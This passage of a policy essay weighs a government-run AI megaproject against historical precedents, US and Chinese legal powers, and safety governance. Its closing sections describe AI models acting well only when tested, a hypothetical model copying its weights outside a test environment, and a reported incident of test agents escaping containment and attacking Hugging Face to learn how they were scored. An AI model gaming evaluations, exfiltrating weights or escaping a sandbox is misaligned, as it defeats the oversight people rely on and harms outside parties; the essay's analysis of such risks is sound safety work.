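Manhattan, Polaris, Apollo and Warp Speed are a poor sample, because people remember projects that worked. The closest failed precedent is Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, a state programme to build AI. It ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about $400 million. The trade ministry gathered researchers from the country's big electronics companies in a new institute in Tokyo and had them build computers that would use many processors at once to reason by logical rules.

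They built such machines, but ordinary computers improved so fast that there was little reason to buy the special ones, and logical rules turned out to be a poor way to capture everyday knowledge. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Meanwhile, a scattered group of researchers, mostly outside Japan, was improving neural networks, which are the basis of today's models. The ministry had set a goal and a schedule and organised its companies, but it had committed to one approach.

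The Superconducting Super Collider had a much clearer goal. American physicists wanted a particle accelerator in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas, to look for the Higgs boson among other things. The estimated cost rose from about $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and Congress cancelled the project in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012 with a smaller machine. A central plan can thus fail for political reasons even when its technical goal is achievable.

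Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 per cent met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. IT projects are especially risky. About 18 per cent of them overran their budgets by more than half, and these overran by 447 per cent on average. Solar power projects did best, with an average overrun of 1 per cent, because builders install the same panel again and again and get better at it.

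These figures show that it would be unwise to promise Congress a date and a price for superintelligence. They don't show that governments plan worse than companies, because the data include private projects too. Data centres, like solar farms, should be easier to predict because they are built from repeated units, but the research carried out in them has no such unit.

*Has Megaproject management lost its way* (Lenfle and Loch, 2017), a chapter in a handbook that Flyvbjerg edited, recommends that modern managers revive some of the older methods. But it warns that some of the early successes may not be repeatable, because fewer groups could interfere with a huge project when it served a national priority.

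### How far Hayek's argument reaches

Hayek gave the classic version of his argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the scattered knowledge he had in mind is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which supplier is about to run short, so a report to a central office would arrive out of date. Prices let people act on this knowledge anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having to know about the mine.

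This objection mostly doesn't apply to a single project, because its head has one goal and can buy steel and labour at market prices. Every large company likewise plans its own work internally while buying from outside markets, as the economist Ronald Coase observed in 1937.

The problem of allocating scarce resources returns when a project is very large. When copper was scarce in the war, Groves borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets at Y-12. Officials could make such decisions case by case because the project was a small part of the war effort. If a trillion-dollar AI cluster had a priority rating, nobody could use the market price of chips and transformers to judge whether a hospital or a car factory needed them more, and officials would have to decide.

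Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering things nobody knows yet, and this version of his argument also applies inside a project. The researchers trying a training method are the ones who know whether it is promising, and some of what they know is a hunch they couldn't defend in a report. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) uses this reasoning to defend duplicate AI projects in the American armed forces, which would be wasteful only if somebody already knew which one would work. Groves and Oppenheimer could use the same kind of knowledge because they kept rival teams going and listened to them. Central direction can therefore coexist with discovery, but only if the centre doesn't eliminate duplicate projects for the sake of order.

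### Which parts of the plan suit AI

Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, compares building a bridge, which mostly uses information engineers already have, with developing a fighter aircraft, which requires them to learn as they go. Only one of the fighters he studied kept both the technology and the role its planners had intended. Frontier AI involves both kinds of work. Building power stations, data centres and secure sites is like building a bridge, and a government could plan it years ahead. Finding the next training method, or learning how to align a much more capable model, is more like developing a fighter.

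The planner would have one advantage over Groves, since the chips in a data centre can train models of many designs. Most of Groves's money went into factories that suited a single process, and the magnets at Y-12 were of little use for gaseous diffusion. When AI methods change within months, the planner can usually redirect the chips and electricity already paid for, although a very different kind of AI might need different hardware. The long-term part of the plan should therefore specify as little as possible about method.

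Experiments are more of a problem, because some abilities and faults appear only in large models. Small training runs are cheap enough to meet Nelson's condition about prototypes, so a project could try dozens of ideas at once, but running several full-size attempts in parallel might cost more than even a government would pay. A project might be able to afford two or three, and its head would have to choose between them on incomplete evidence, as Conant feared.

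AI also has no agreed end point, whereas the Manhattan Project had a clear test of success in whether the bomb exploded. Laye doubts that a new Manhattan Project is feasible, and proposes instead that the government define a target and test for it while companies do most of the work, as in Operation Warp Speed. His target is an AI system that does AI research and achieves ten years of progress in the field in one. This is a better target than "AGI", but testing for it would require an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without the system, which gets harder to make as more of the research depends on AI. A safety target would be even harder to test, because a capable model might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. Passing would therefore not be proof in the way that a successful vaccine trial is. A government could contract for AI research as it did for vaccines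 under Warp Speed only to the extent that it had tests that developers and their models could not game.

AI companies sell products long before they reach their final goal, which earns them money and lets them learn from millions of customers, whereas the Manhattan Project had nothing to show until the end. A secret national project would lose most of that feedback. But AI arrives in generations, so a government could pay for one generation at a time, as Belfield proposed for his allied partnership, and change the plan after seeing the results.

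The project's purpose matters at least as much as any of this. Nelson recommended parallel development when time is too short to try the alternatives one after another. When time matters less, he advised doing more background research before starting development. The Manhattan Project's methods were therefore suited to winning a race. A project meant to win time for alignment would work more sequentially, training a larger model only after researchers understood the last one. It would need a safety case at each stage, the kind of proof Groves decided to do without. He wrote that he "could never afford the luxury of awaiting the proof of one step" before taking the next.

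## Who would give the orders, and would companies have to obey?

Groves could build factories before anybody had proved they would work because he had the authority to order them. Nobody had that authority in the first years of the American bomb programme. On 19 October 1939 President Roosevelt wrote to Albert Einstein that he had set up a committee to study uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). The committee's chairman was Lyman Briggs, a government physicist.

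Ord says the work was stuck for three years in a badly run committee with little money. British scientists sent over the MAUD report on their latest bomb research, and Briggs filed it without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Three years may be an overestimate, since *Manhattan Project*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, says the original committee lasted only until June 1940, and the government committed to an all-out effort in December 1941. Even so, the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before it made a major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

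### From Roosevelt to the contractors

Roosevelt ended the lack of direction by giving uranium policy to a few people who could make decisions. The engineer Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, took all uranium work away from the body that had housed Briggs's committee. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how he then split the research among three scientists. Harold Urey was responsible for diffusion, centrifuges and heavy water, Ernest Lawrence for electromagnetic separation and plutonium, and Arthur Compton for the chain reaction and the theory of the weapon. The Army put Groves in charge in September 1942.

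| Level | Who | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| President | Roosevelt | Whether to build the bomb; relations with Britain |
| Top Policy Group | Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall, Bush and Conant | Broad policy |
| Military Policy Committee | One member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office | Supervision of Groves |
| Commander | Groves | Sites, contracts, money, security and which methods to pursue |
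| Laboratory and plants | Oppenheimer at Los Alamos; DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman at the factories | How to design the bomb and run the plants |

Stimson wanted seven or nine people on the committee above Groves, but Groves argued for three so that it could decide quickly. The drawback of such a short chain of command was that few people knew about the project. Wallace knew, but Harry Truman, who replaced him as vice-president in January 1945, got a full briefing only after Roosevelt died that April.

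### Why contractors did what Groves asked

In wartime, a factory filled its orders according to their priority ratings. *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the Manhattan Project's internal history, records that the project began in July 1942 with a rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction, because a higher one would have attracted attention. Its rating did not reach AA-1 until July 1944. But Groves had permission to put the top rating, AAA, on particular orders when he could justify it.

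Groves got that permission in September 1942 from Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board. By his own account, as condensed in bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, he threatened to recommend abandoning the project if Nelson refused. The engineering firm Stone and Webster had estimated that a higher rating, AA-1 instead of AA-3, would shorten one construction job by three months. Conant later counted the AAA rating among the project's turning points, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*.

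The contracts removed most of the companies' other reasons to resist. The government paid their costs plus a fixed fee, so they risked little of their own money. DuPont asked for a fee of one dollar. It had no plutonium business to protect, because the government owned the plants and was the only customer. DuPont's directors were reluctant to take the job, but Groves persuaded them by appealing to patriotism and promising to cover the company's losses, so he never had to find out whether he could force them. DuPont left the job soon after the war.

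An AI company has its own product, hundreds of millions of customers, and investors who expect a return, so a government that wanted to direct one would have to rely much more on compulsion. An American president has five main levers.

| Lever | What it can force | What it can't force |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Government orders first; reports on AI work | Probably not a new kind of model |
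| Export controls | Keeping a model from foreigners, including a company's own staff | Training or sharing anything |
| Procurement | Acceptance of government terms by companies that want the business | Anything from a company willing to lose it |
| Ownership shares | Whatever the attached votes and vetoes allow | Decisions at companies outside the scheme |
| A new law | Licences, limits, a merger or full nationalisation | Researchers staying in their jobs |

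### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in the act's first title. The government can require companies to fill its orders first, which it does regularly. It can also make companies accept contracts and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as the president thinks necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so nobody knows how far that power extends.

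In theory, the government could use it to claim most of the chips and create a national project without a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

The government has a weaker case under the act when it wants something a company does not make. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If Hegseth only wanted to remove those restrictions from the contract, he could argue that he was ordering an existing product on new terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the act's wording slightly favours him. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, he would seem to be ordering a new product.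 By default, regulations let a company refuse a priority order for an item it does not supply. The Supreme Court has also recently been sceptical of presidents who claim sweeping powers under vague laws.

A national project would have to demand far more than retraining. It would require companies to work with their rivals to build new models to a design someone else chose. A court probably wouldn't interpret a law about filling orders as giving the government the power to demand all that.

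No president has tested the Defense Production Act's strongest powers on a frontier model, and the act was due to expire in December 2026 unless Congress renewed it (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Its gentler provisions are slow. The voluntary agreements between munitions makers that Trump authorised in June 2026 had taken nine months to arrange (Defense Daily, *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*).

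### Why a president can't simply seize a company

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He said the army could not do without steel and that his constitutional powers as president authorized the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that only Congress could make such a policy, and Congress had decided in 1947 not to let presidents seize plants to settle strikes.

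Courts now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. Seizing an AI company on presidential authority alone would fall into the second or third category.

Truman did have a legal route under the Defense Production Act, which then allowed the government to requisition property under certain conditions, but his lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress let that part of the act lapse in 1953. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows a president to take over a plant that refuses certain priority orders for the armed forces. However, it covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for military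 use, and a chatbot fits that description poorly.

### How the government switched off Fable 5

The government showed in June 2026 that it could stop the use of a frontier model without seizing anything. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before letting any foreign nationals use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and its own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

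Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, Reuters reported in the Miami Herald (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic obeyed the directive, although it thought the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a fair and transparent process set by law.

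The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, does not count as an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) makes both points and notes that one of Anthropic's customers had already sued. Anthropic negotiated rather than suing. On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and it withdrew the controls altogether about two and a half weeks after the first letter.

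The decision also bypassed other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that they had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A normal licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Roosevelt's small group at least included the Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff.

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order on reviewing models before release, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on their hacking ability. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing. The scheme looks like oversight but leaves out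 "the ability to say no", according to the law firm Jones Walker.

Even this mild order nearly failed. In May Trump cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington. The draft would have allowed 90 days for the review. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Trump's former adviser David Sacks had phoned him that morning. A programme that depended on the president's support would be vulnerable to the same kind of call.

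The order and the letter reinforce each other, though perhaps not by design. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary route. At the government's request, another developer released its next models first to a small group of partners. A president can therefore delay or stop a release quite effectively, at least until a company goes to court. But an export control cannot make Anthropic train a particular model or share its methods with Google.

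### Contracts and shares

Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act but used procurement instead. In March 2026 he declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", ordered its products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued under two laws, and the courts reached different results. A federal judge in California found that the government had punished the company for criticising the government's views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other law. It ruled that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

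The ban did not make Anthropic give in. Its Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, about 2 per cent of what it spent on compute in the first half of 2026. The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic because it had other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified networks. Competition between developers gives the government bargaining power, which it would lose if it merged them into one project.

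The government might gain influence over AI companies by owning shares in them. Senator Sanders wants it to hold half of each big AI company, with votes and board seats, and Trump was considering smaller stakes in June. The rights attached to the shares matter more than their number. In 2025 the government acquired about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel without a board seat, and promised to vote with the board on most matters. In the same year it took a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives the president more control than the Intel stake does because it allows him to veto certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving production abroad.

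A golden share in each leading developer, with a veto over large training runs, would amount to government approval of models. Sanders's plan could go further, because with half the votes at every major company, the government could block any director it disliked and press the boards to pool their work. That would come close to a national project, although directors would still have duties to the private shareholders. Companies are unlikely to give up half their shares voluntarily, so the plan would probably need an act of Congress. Ackerman's plan to confiscate companies without payment also faces an obstacle in the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use.

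Congress has the power to create a state monopoly, and did so with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a new civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it. Private companies could not own reactors until 1954. That monopoly was cheap to create because the government had already paid for the plants. Buying out the leading AI developers would cost at least hundreds of billions of dollars. The bills now before Congress would let officials stop dangerous models but not direct development.

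### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

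The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal agencies, and it has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and recommend what the government should do. It will also look at how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI incidents. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting the force as a regulator. But the force's members can use the powers of their own offices. Michael, for example, has a say in what technology the Pentagon buys.

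The force is closer to Roosevelt's uranium committee of 1939 than to the Top Policy Group of 1941, because its main task is to study a technology and advise on it. Unlike the committee, it has a deadline, and its members are more senior. A president who wanted a national project could start with these people, but would still have to find money, a commander and a legal way to make the companies obey.

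### What Beijing can order

China's government has more power over companies. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the work of the intelligence services. Big technology companies have Communist Party committees, and in 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. Regulators can also act with little warning, as they did in November 2020 when they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. A company facing such an order has little hope of winning a court ruling against the government like the one in *Youngstown*.

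Beijing has tried to divide AI work among companies. In 2017 it named a "national team" in which Baidu took self-driving cars, Alibaba took smart cities and Tencent took medical imaging. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, all three built general-purpose language models and competed with one another anyway.

China has not announced a national project to build AGI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, with adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. The government might be running a secret project, but this would need many advanced chips, and China's best-known developers are short of them.

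China knows how to organise a centrally run project. In 1962 it put Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of a 15-member commission for its nuclear weapons programme, and it tested a bomb two years later. In December 2025 Reuters described a secret national effort to build the machines that make the most advanced chips, with Huawei coordinating companies and state institutes across the country. Reuters's sources compared it to the Manhattan Project. The engineers have a clear target because ASML already sells such a machine. Beijing seems more willing to give central orders when it knows what it wants built, and leaves the search for better models to competing companies.

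### Staff can resign

Whoever commanded an AI project would depend on people who now work for the companies. When Truman seized the steel mills, his commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government, since nobody else could. Groves and Oppenheimer first planned to make the Los Alamos scientists army officers, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and the laboratory stayed civilian under a contract with the University of California.

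AI researchers have a lot of power over their employers because they can threaten to leave. OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it took him back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft.

Government orders can also deprive a project of its own experts. Lutnick's letter applied to Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks, until the department exempted them from the rule on Mythos 5. A longer ban would have kept them away from the models they had helped build.

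The Defense Production Act lets a president compel companies to perform contracts "other than contracts of employment", so it does not bind researchers to their jobs, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce clauses that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who disliked the new leadership could therefore move to another American company or, if the project had absorbed every American company, to one abroad.

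## Would one command manage catastrophic risk better?

A government that could make AI developers obey would become responsible for the risks they take. The Manhattan Project is an unusually clear precedent, because its leaders had to ask whether testing their bomb might kill everyone on Earth. They settled the question in secret, within their own chain of command. Their answer was right, but their method of reaching it may not have been good.

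### The bomb and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists in Berkeley to work on the theory of the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make light atoms fuse and release far more energy. He realised that the same heat might fuse nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea. If each reaction set off others, the fusion could spread around the world.

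Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan, where his superior, Arthur Compton, was on holiday, to tell him about Teller's idea. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but most accounts put it in 1942. Compton later said it would have been better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, checked Teller's idea. In an interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Bethe recalled that he found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed.

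Fusion can spread through the air only if it adds more energy than the hot air loses, mainly through escaping radiation from its electrons. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller published the full calculation within Los Alamos as report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after the first test. They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* adds that no nuclear bomb could create the necessary conditions.

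The margin was narrowest at tens of billions of degrees, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Horgan also quotes, thinks this made the three physicists a little uncomfortable, and they did call for further work. Another group repeated the analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached the same conclusion. In the 1970s scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a runaway reaction could happen only if the oceans had twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb were at least a hundred thousand times as powerful as any ever tested.

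The project's most famous risk threshold is doubtful. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had agreed to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, about a ninth of that. Bethe denied that there was any threshold, because ignition was "simply impossible". Nautilus also questions how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of her quotations closely match Compton's 1956 memoir. If Bethe was right, the project never decided how much risk to humanity was acceptable, because its physicists thought there was none.

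Ord credits the scientists with taking Teller seriously, but he criticises the conditions in which they checked his concern. Secrecy ruled out any outside review. The scientists wanted their country to have the bomb, which gave them a reason to accept a reassuring answer. Ord also doubts that a handful of people in one country had the right to decide for everyone else. At the first test, even Conant briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Public discussion of that risk began only in March 1946, eight months after the test, when Bethe (1946) addressed it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

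Ord cites Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, as evidence that such experts can be badly wrong. By his figures, Los Alamos expected 5 megatons and got about three times as much. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the prediction at 6 to 7 megatons and says fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. The fallout reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers had assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the lithium-6 they were relying on.

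Predicting the size of an explosion is harder than what LA-602 attempted. The prediction requires physicists to get every important reaction right, while LA-602 only had to show that the worst case fell short of a limit. But the physicists at Castle Bravo left a reaction out, and pessimistic assumptions about nitrogen do not protect against that kind of mistake. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller themselves could not rule out some more complicated form of burning.

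### What a risk estimate leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this worry into a formula. A calculated risk is the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The real risk also includes the chance that the argument is wrong:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a million. We are 99 per cent sure of its argument, and think there would be a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument were wrong. Then:

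0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

This is eleven times the calculated risk, and most of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. More precise calculations would hardly help, because even if they reduced the report's own figure to zero, the total would still be 0.00001.

A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a particle collider in New York that turned out to be safe but had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument.

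A second argument can greatly reduce the risk if it doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only once in 10,000 cases, and the total risk in the example falls to about 0.0000011. CERN's physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate, and then that dense stars would not have survived if such black holes were both stable and dangerous. Two teams that share a mistaken assumption would provide much less protection.

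For AI, the second half of the formula matters even more. Bethe could start from well-tested theories of how nuclei collide and hot gases radiate, but nobody has a theory that predicts whether a trained model will escape human control. A safety case for a powerful model could put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, while independent reviewers might think its argument is as likely to be wrong as right. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent if the argument was wrong, the total risk would be about 1 in 200, almost regardless of the number in the safety case.

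Those figures are illustrative, and experts would disagree about all of them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to rely on rough, disputed judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. It also rejects the objection that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by imagining a tiny chance of disaster, because the chances that AI researchers give are far from tiny.

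### Apollo 1 and *Challenger*

A single command can also overlook a danger that requires no new science to understand. On 27 January 1967 a flash fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a launch pad test of their Apollo 1 spacecraft. Pure oxygen filled the cabin, and engineers knew that ordinary materials burn fiercely in it. NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) calls the conditions "extremely hazardous" but says that neither the agency nor its contractor had recognised this, so they had not taken adequate precautions.

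NASA redesigned the spacecraft and classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. It also redefined who was responsible for test procedures and set up an independent Office of Flight Safety. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which reports to both NASA and Congress. Astronauts did not fly again until October 1968. A company racing a close rival would find it hard to wait 20 months, but NASA controlled the whole programme and still met Kennedy's deadline.

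These reforms did not prevent the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather might make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Their managers overruled them, and the officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the objection. All seven people on board died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it nearer 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in the program's 135 flights.

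### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features meant to prevent this sort of failure in a government AGI project, but takes no position on whether there should be one. The table lists the features, with some names simplified.

| Feature | Who reports to whom | What can stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of dangers | Technical teams report to the board, senior officials, auditors and risk monitors | A report can lead to a pause |
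| Emergency pauses | Technical staff go to a duty officer and then up the chain of command | The duty officer, at the request of any technical employee or on the president's order |
| Oversight board | Technical teams present safety cases to a board of civilian experts | The board, unless a supermajority agrees to continue |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors examine the safety work; a separate team estimates the risk at each checkpoint | Neither has a veto, but both assess emergency pauses |
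| Intelligence and planning | A body separate from the developers advises the government on rivals and crises | Nothing directly; it plans what to do after a halt |
| Verification project | A national laboratory outside the project develops ways to check treaties | Nothing directly; it helps countries confirm that others have halted |
| Plan for automated research | Safety teams write the plan and the board approves it | Fixed limits on AI systems' authority and on how much they speed up research |

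Technical teams would report every quarter, and also whenever a model's effective compute grew by a set amount or the model showed a listed dangerous ability. Reporting would start well before the point where work must stop. An employee who thought managers were ignoring a danger could take the dispute to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. Someone else could present the case to keep the employee anonymous.

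The board would be stronger than its nearest equivalent in the Manhattan Project. In 1945 four physicists advised the Interim Committee on the use of the bomb, but they weren't members and their advice wasn't binding. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her board legal power over large training runs and over how the project uses its own models. She would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, although she admits the two overlap. If China seemed close behind, the board might well accept more risk without saying so.

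### One bad test result

Suppose the project doubles the compute behind a training run and has to repeat its tests. An engineer finds that the half-trained model has tried to copy its weights to a computer outside the test environment. The engineer calls the duty officer, who stops the run. The officer has had no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production line pull a cord to stop the line.

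Within an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the auditors and the risk monitors. If they find it credible, it goes to the board and a senior official a few hours later. The president could hear sooner through an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the White House. In exercises, the State Department tries to deliver CRITIC messages in under ten minutes.

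The technical team then investigates. Training the model until the behaviour disappears could just teach the model to hide it. The run can restart only if the team presents a safety case and a supermajority of the board accepts it. If the board refuses, the planning body's prepared response is for the United States to tell China about the pause, show it evidence of the danger if possible, and propose a treaty. The verification project's work would help each country check that the other had stopped.

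This system would probably handle an obvious danger well. It would do less about dangers that nobody recognises, like the oxygen in Apollo 1, or about a model that behaves well because it can tell that it is being tested. American regulators can limit a reactor design's expected rate of major meltdowns to less than one in 10,000 years because engineers have long records of how pumps and valves fail, but there are no such records for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that watertight safety cases for much more advanced models may not be possible yet, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Its leaders would then face pressure to relax the rules to keep up with foreign rivals.

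### How the companies manage risk now

AI companies already have some of these features, but each company writes its own rules and can change them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one standard without worrying about domestic competitors.

The companies' own risk assessments are also uneven in quality. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined one in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and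 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

METR accepted Anthropic's low estimate of the risk but not all of the argument for it. An argument that relies on models' limited capability gets weaker with every new model, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. But Anthropic let outsiders examine its reasoning and publish their criticism, which the Manhattan Project never did before its first test.

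The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a failure of containment. As Gibbons describes it, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents in an environment that should have been sealed. Some of them set up their own message board, found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help with their task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated this way and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

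A single project could have had the same accident, because it would also have to run such tests. Hastings-Woodhouse's system depends on tests to discover dangerous abilities, so it needs to treat the tests themselves as hazardous, as NASA learned to do with pure oxygen. The main advantage of one command would have been the power to order every team to adopt the same containment rules the next day, while separate companies had to decide for themselves what to change.

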